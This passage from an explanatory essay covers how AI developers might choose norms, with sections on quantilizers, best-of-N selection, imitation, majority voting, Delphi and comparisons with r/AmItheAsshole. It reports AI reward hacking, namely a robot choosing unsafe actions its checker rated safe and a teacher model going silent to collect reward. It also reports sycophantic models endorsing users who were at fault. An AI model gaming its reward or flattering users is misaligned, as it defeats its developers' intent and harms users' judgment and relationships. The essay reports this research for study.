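Each reply also has a hidden cost, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by that cost and adding up over all replies gives

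expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

Suppose that one human reply in 1,000 does serious harm. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10 percent of replies does serious harm at most once in 100 replies, and one that keeps the top 1 percent at most once in 10. An optimizer could do serious harm every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes the proposal, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

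However, the guarantee protects only against harm that people rarely do. In the earlier example of an insult on a forum, 32 percent of replies joined in. If the score happens to reward joining in, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10 percent could join in every time, because the guarantee caps the rate at ten times 32 percent, which is more than 100 percent.

As *explained simply quantilizers* warns, repeated choices also weaken the guarantee because their effects can multiply. If a system keeps the top 10 percent at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely as it was among people. This matters for harms that take all ten steps, such as gradually talking someone into a bad decision.

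A quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the assumption that hidden effects are only harmful. Some human actions do far more good than any score records, and a quantilizer might discard them. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation still has a guarantee, according to *when to use quantilization*.

A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N replies from a base model and returning the highest-scoring one. This makes any reply at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this popular method, called "best-of-N", can fail when the score is a poor guide to what the developer wants. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a failure in robots. As the robot chose from more candidate actions, it more often picked unsafe ones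 that its checking program had predicted to be safe. In one test, the robot almost never completed the task safely with this program but always did with a perfect one.

### Problems with copying

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects that a machine often can't do what a person does, and that the closest imitation may then be a bad one. In his example, from Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 percent. A robot can stack the blocks, but needs ten seconds. It can knock them over just as a person would, so knocking them over may be the closest imitation.

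If the robot always fails, it matches the person 5 percent of the time, but if it stacks the blocks slowly, it never does, because the person never takes ten seconds. By several natural measures of similarity, failing every time is therefore the best imitation. But the trainer wants the robot to succeed slowly, which no person in the data ever did.

When someone describes a bereavement online, people often reply that they have been through the same thing. A chatbot that copied this reply would be saying something false, because it has not had the experience. To be honest, it might begin by saying that it is a program, which almost nobody in the corpus would have written.

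Christiano suggests falling back on maximizing a score, such as people's ratings of how well an action achieves what the demonstrator intended, though he worries about the risks of maximization. Developers already do something similar in post-training. They reward an assistant for good answers and penalize it for moving too far from the base model, so that it still resembles the people whose text the base model learned from.

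*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a model close to its base model during reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that it will behave as people do. Imitation training can't establish what people would never do, especially in new situations, so the base model gives some probability to behavior that no person would show. Reinforcement learning can then make that behavior common.

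In one experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited how far the model could move from its base model. The tighter limit allowed roughly enough change for behavior with a probability of one in 22,000 to become normal. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

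Michael Cohen is an author of both this result and the defense of imitation. The two are compatible because the defense applies to a system that only imitates, while today's assistants also learn from rewards. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help whenever it is unsure what people would do. In theory, a system that stays close to this imitator would also stay close to what people would do, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

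### What people do, approve of and post

What people do on average also differs from what they approve of on average. In the whistleblower's dilemma, someone witnesses a crime and has to decide whether to report it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six language models on versions of this dilemma, varying how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the offender. Researchers asked each model whether reporting was right, whether people report such crimes, and whether the model itself would.

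The models almost always answered that reporting was right, but predicted that people would report offenders much less often, particularly when the offender was a friend or relative. When a best friend was burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report him because of the harm to others, but that many people would stay silent out of loyalty. The models' own decisions mostly matched their answers about what was right.

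These are models' predictions about people, and the researchers checked them against only four annotators in a pilot study. If the predictions are accurate, a model that imitated what people do would often protect the burglar, while one that imitated what people approve of would report him. The researchers consider the models' own decisions too rigid because those decisions take so little account of relationships. Someone who thinks friendship doesn't excuse burglary would say the models decided correctly.

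What people post online can differ from what they would do themselves. A man who would never report his own brother can tell a stranger to report theirs, because he won't face the consequences. Readers who disagree with a post often stay silent, so a model trained on such text learns mainly what the people who do post say to strangers.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Even if a developer knew what everyone approved of, the majority's opinions might be inconsistent. Suppose three members of a forum each answer three questions about a rude comment, and each answers consistently.

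| | P: The comment is an insult | If P then Q: If it is an insult, the moderator should delete it | Q: The moderator should delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The second member thinks that forums should tolerate insults, and the third thinks that the comment was a joke, so together they outvote the first member, who wants it deleted. But a majority believes that the comment is an insult, and a majority believes that the moderator should delete it if it is. No member holds all three majority opinions. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

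Sampling at low temperature works like a majority vote, so a model that had learned from these three members equally would contradict itself if a user asked the questions in separate conversations. Drawing each answer at random from the mixture would produce the same contradiction about 30 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). A model that works out who is speaking and continues as that person would always be consistent, but its answers would depend on which member it picked.

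The forum could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third from those results. The moderator would then delete the comment. If the forum voted directly on what the moderator should do, the comment would stay. The members' opinions are the same under both procedures, so someone has to choose between the procedures for some other reason.

### Delphi

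In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that gave a moral judgment on almost any action a user described. It learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers. Some of the underlying material came from online forums. One of the bank's sources took its longer cases from Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole and kept only those on which voters strongly agreed.

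Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) note in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that the developers described the collection as a record of what the participants thought, not as a standard to follow. But a user who asks a program whether an action is wrong and gets the answer "yes" will probably take it as a judgment, not as a report on what crowdworkers think. Zeerak Talat and colleagues published a critique of such systems in 2022.

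Delphi's developers also tested whether it recognized the same human rights for everyone, combining 38 rights with 213 groups of people. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test on four newer open models. The models denied rights less often when a statement said a group "should have" a right than when it said the group "has" it. The researchers infer that models have learned people's aspirations to be less biased. The test may be too strict when it uses "has", because a model that denies that poor people have a certain right could be correctly describing a country where they don't.

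In the same work, Alizadeh and colleagues had base models label moral claims without human answers, using a method that looks for labels that predict and don't contradict one another. This cut failures on the human rights test to 4.1 percent, compared with about 12 percent for the base models and 10 percent for their chat versions. Making judgments consistent can evidently remove some prejudice. But in the rude comment case, changing any one of the majority's three answers would restore consistency, so we can't use consistency to tell which of them is wrong.

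### Comparing models with r/AmItheAsshole

On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were in and ask whether they were at fault. Commenters can blame the poster, the other side, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The highest-scoring comment becomes the official verdict. The verdict isn't an average of the comments, because one popular comment can outweigh many that disagree.

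In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave 10,826 of these posts to seven models. In one post, a woman refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. Reddit users blamed her, GPT-4 blamed no one, and Claude Haiku praised her for helping her sister become more independent. The models often disagreed with each other, but their combined verdicts came close to those of Reddit users.

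In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues compared models with the whole range of comments instead of the official verdict. For each of 1,618 dilemmas, they asked each model for a verdict as many times as people had commented, then compared how often people and the model found the poster's behavior acceptable. For the best single models, the difference averaged 25 percentage points. It was small when people agreed but rose to about 34 points when they were evenly split. In those cases, models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually that the behavior was acceptable.

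The models ran at a temperature of 1, so a low temperature can't explain this uniformity. Their reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. The models' ten most common values made up 82 percent of all the values in their reasons, compared with 35 percent for people's top ten. Autonomy appeared about four times as often in the models' reasons as in people's.

But the models judged slightly different text than the people did. To prevent models from recalling the original threads, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never recognized as coming from the forum. The rewriting may have removed some of the details that divided the commenters.

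Models also tend to side with whoever is asking. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault 51 percent of the time. That figure alone doesn't prove a bias, because random answers would give about the same result on these posts. But on general requests for advice, the models also endorsed users' actions 47 percent more often than people did.

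In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher. A developer who replaced the forum's average with users' ratings could therefore get a model that is worse for its users and the people around them.

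A model may not have a stable verdict to compare with Reddit's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made small changes to 2,939 posts. Changing a trivial detail altered 7.5 percent of verdicts, little more than asking the same question twice did. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 percent. The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered more. When they varied the order or placement of the instructions, or gave the model only the story, 36 percent of verdicts stayed the same throughout. The models in these comparisons are well behind those of late 2026, which may be more stable.

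Closer agreement with the forum would not necessarily make a model better. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026), which covers 126,716 of the forum's comments, reports that bias between social groups predicts how commenters judge posters. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), researchers swapped the genders in posts from the forum and found that models assigned blame differently to men and women. If the forum and a model favor the same group, their agreement will make the model look better than it is.

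*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning, distinguishes whether a model reflects human values from whether it applies the right moral principles to a case. Comparisons with Reddit address only the first question. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly warn that matching people's judgments may be an inadequate test of moral competence.

### Other standards

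A developer could choose exemplary speakers instead of averaging everyone. Microsoft did this when it based XiaoIce on users who didn't swear or bully. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more public group, the guests on a Danish radio program that has given advice on listeners' problems since 2003. The program usually has three guests on a panel and tries to vary their age, gender, occupation and home region. The researchers extracted the panels' advice on 3,023 dilemmas and measured how often models recommended the same actions.

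The program's long popularity suggests that many Danes find the advice reasonable. But Kostiuk and colleagues point out that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air, and that producers may prefer entertaining dilemmas to common ones. More generally, whoever picks the exemplary speakers has already decided which norms are good.

Giving every group equal weight would stop the most active group from dominating, but the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. In the example of the insult, groups A, B and C wrote 50, 30 and 20 percent of the replies. With equal weights, ignoring the insult remains the most common response, at 43 percent, and objecting rises to 30 percent. If the developer then divides group B into three age groups that behave alike, making five groups in total, objecting becomes the most common response, at 42 percent, even though nobody has changed their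 behavior.

Demographic categories such as age and gender may also be poor guides to values. Sorensen (2025) found in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that grouping people by the values behind their judgments predicted those judgments far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups. A developer who grouped people by values would still have to decide how many groups to create.

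Sorensen favors keeping several sets of norms available. A model could present a range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or vary its answers in the same proportions as a population. Sorensen found that ordinary instruction training makes models worse at representing this variety, and developed a training method that improves both variety and instruction following.

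This approach avoids declaring one group's norms correct, but someone must still decide which answers count as reasonable and what the model does when nobody has specified a perspective. It also can't settle cases where the model has to act. A moderation program can present three views of a rude comment, but it must still delete the comment or leave it up. If users choose the norms themselves, a person who has treated a friend badly can choose norms that excuse it.

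Finally, a developer could survey a representative sample of the public, including people who never post. In the invented town, this would show that only 15 percent of residents approve of mocking newcomers. But the developer would first have to decide which public to ask. Kostiuk and colleagues note that small talk on public transport is normal in the United States but unusual in Denmark. A majority may also support treating a minority unfairly, and its answers to related questions may contradict one another.

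People's answers can also depend on what they know about other people's. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, then asked them again. Among those who learned how the forum had split but saw none of its arguments, 15.9 percent of judgments changed or became less confident, compared with 5.3 percent among those who saw no information about other people's views. Some people may have had good reason to reconsider, and others may just have followed the crowd. Anyone who surveys the public about a model's norms must therefore decide whether to show participants each other's answers, and that decision could affect which norm gets the most support.
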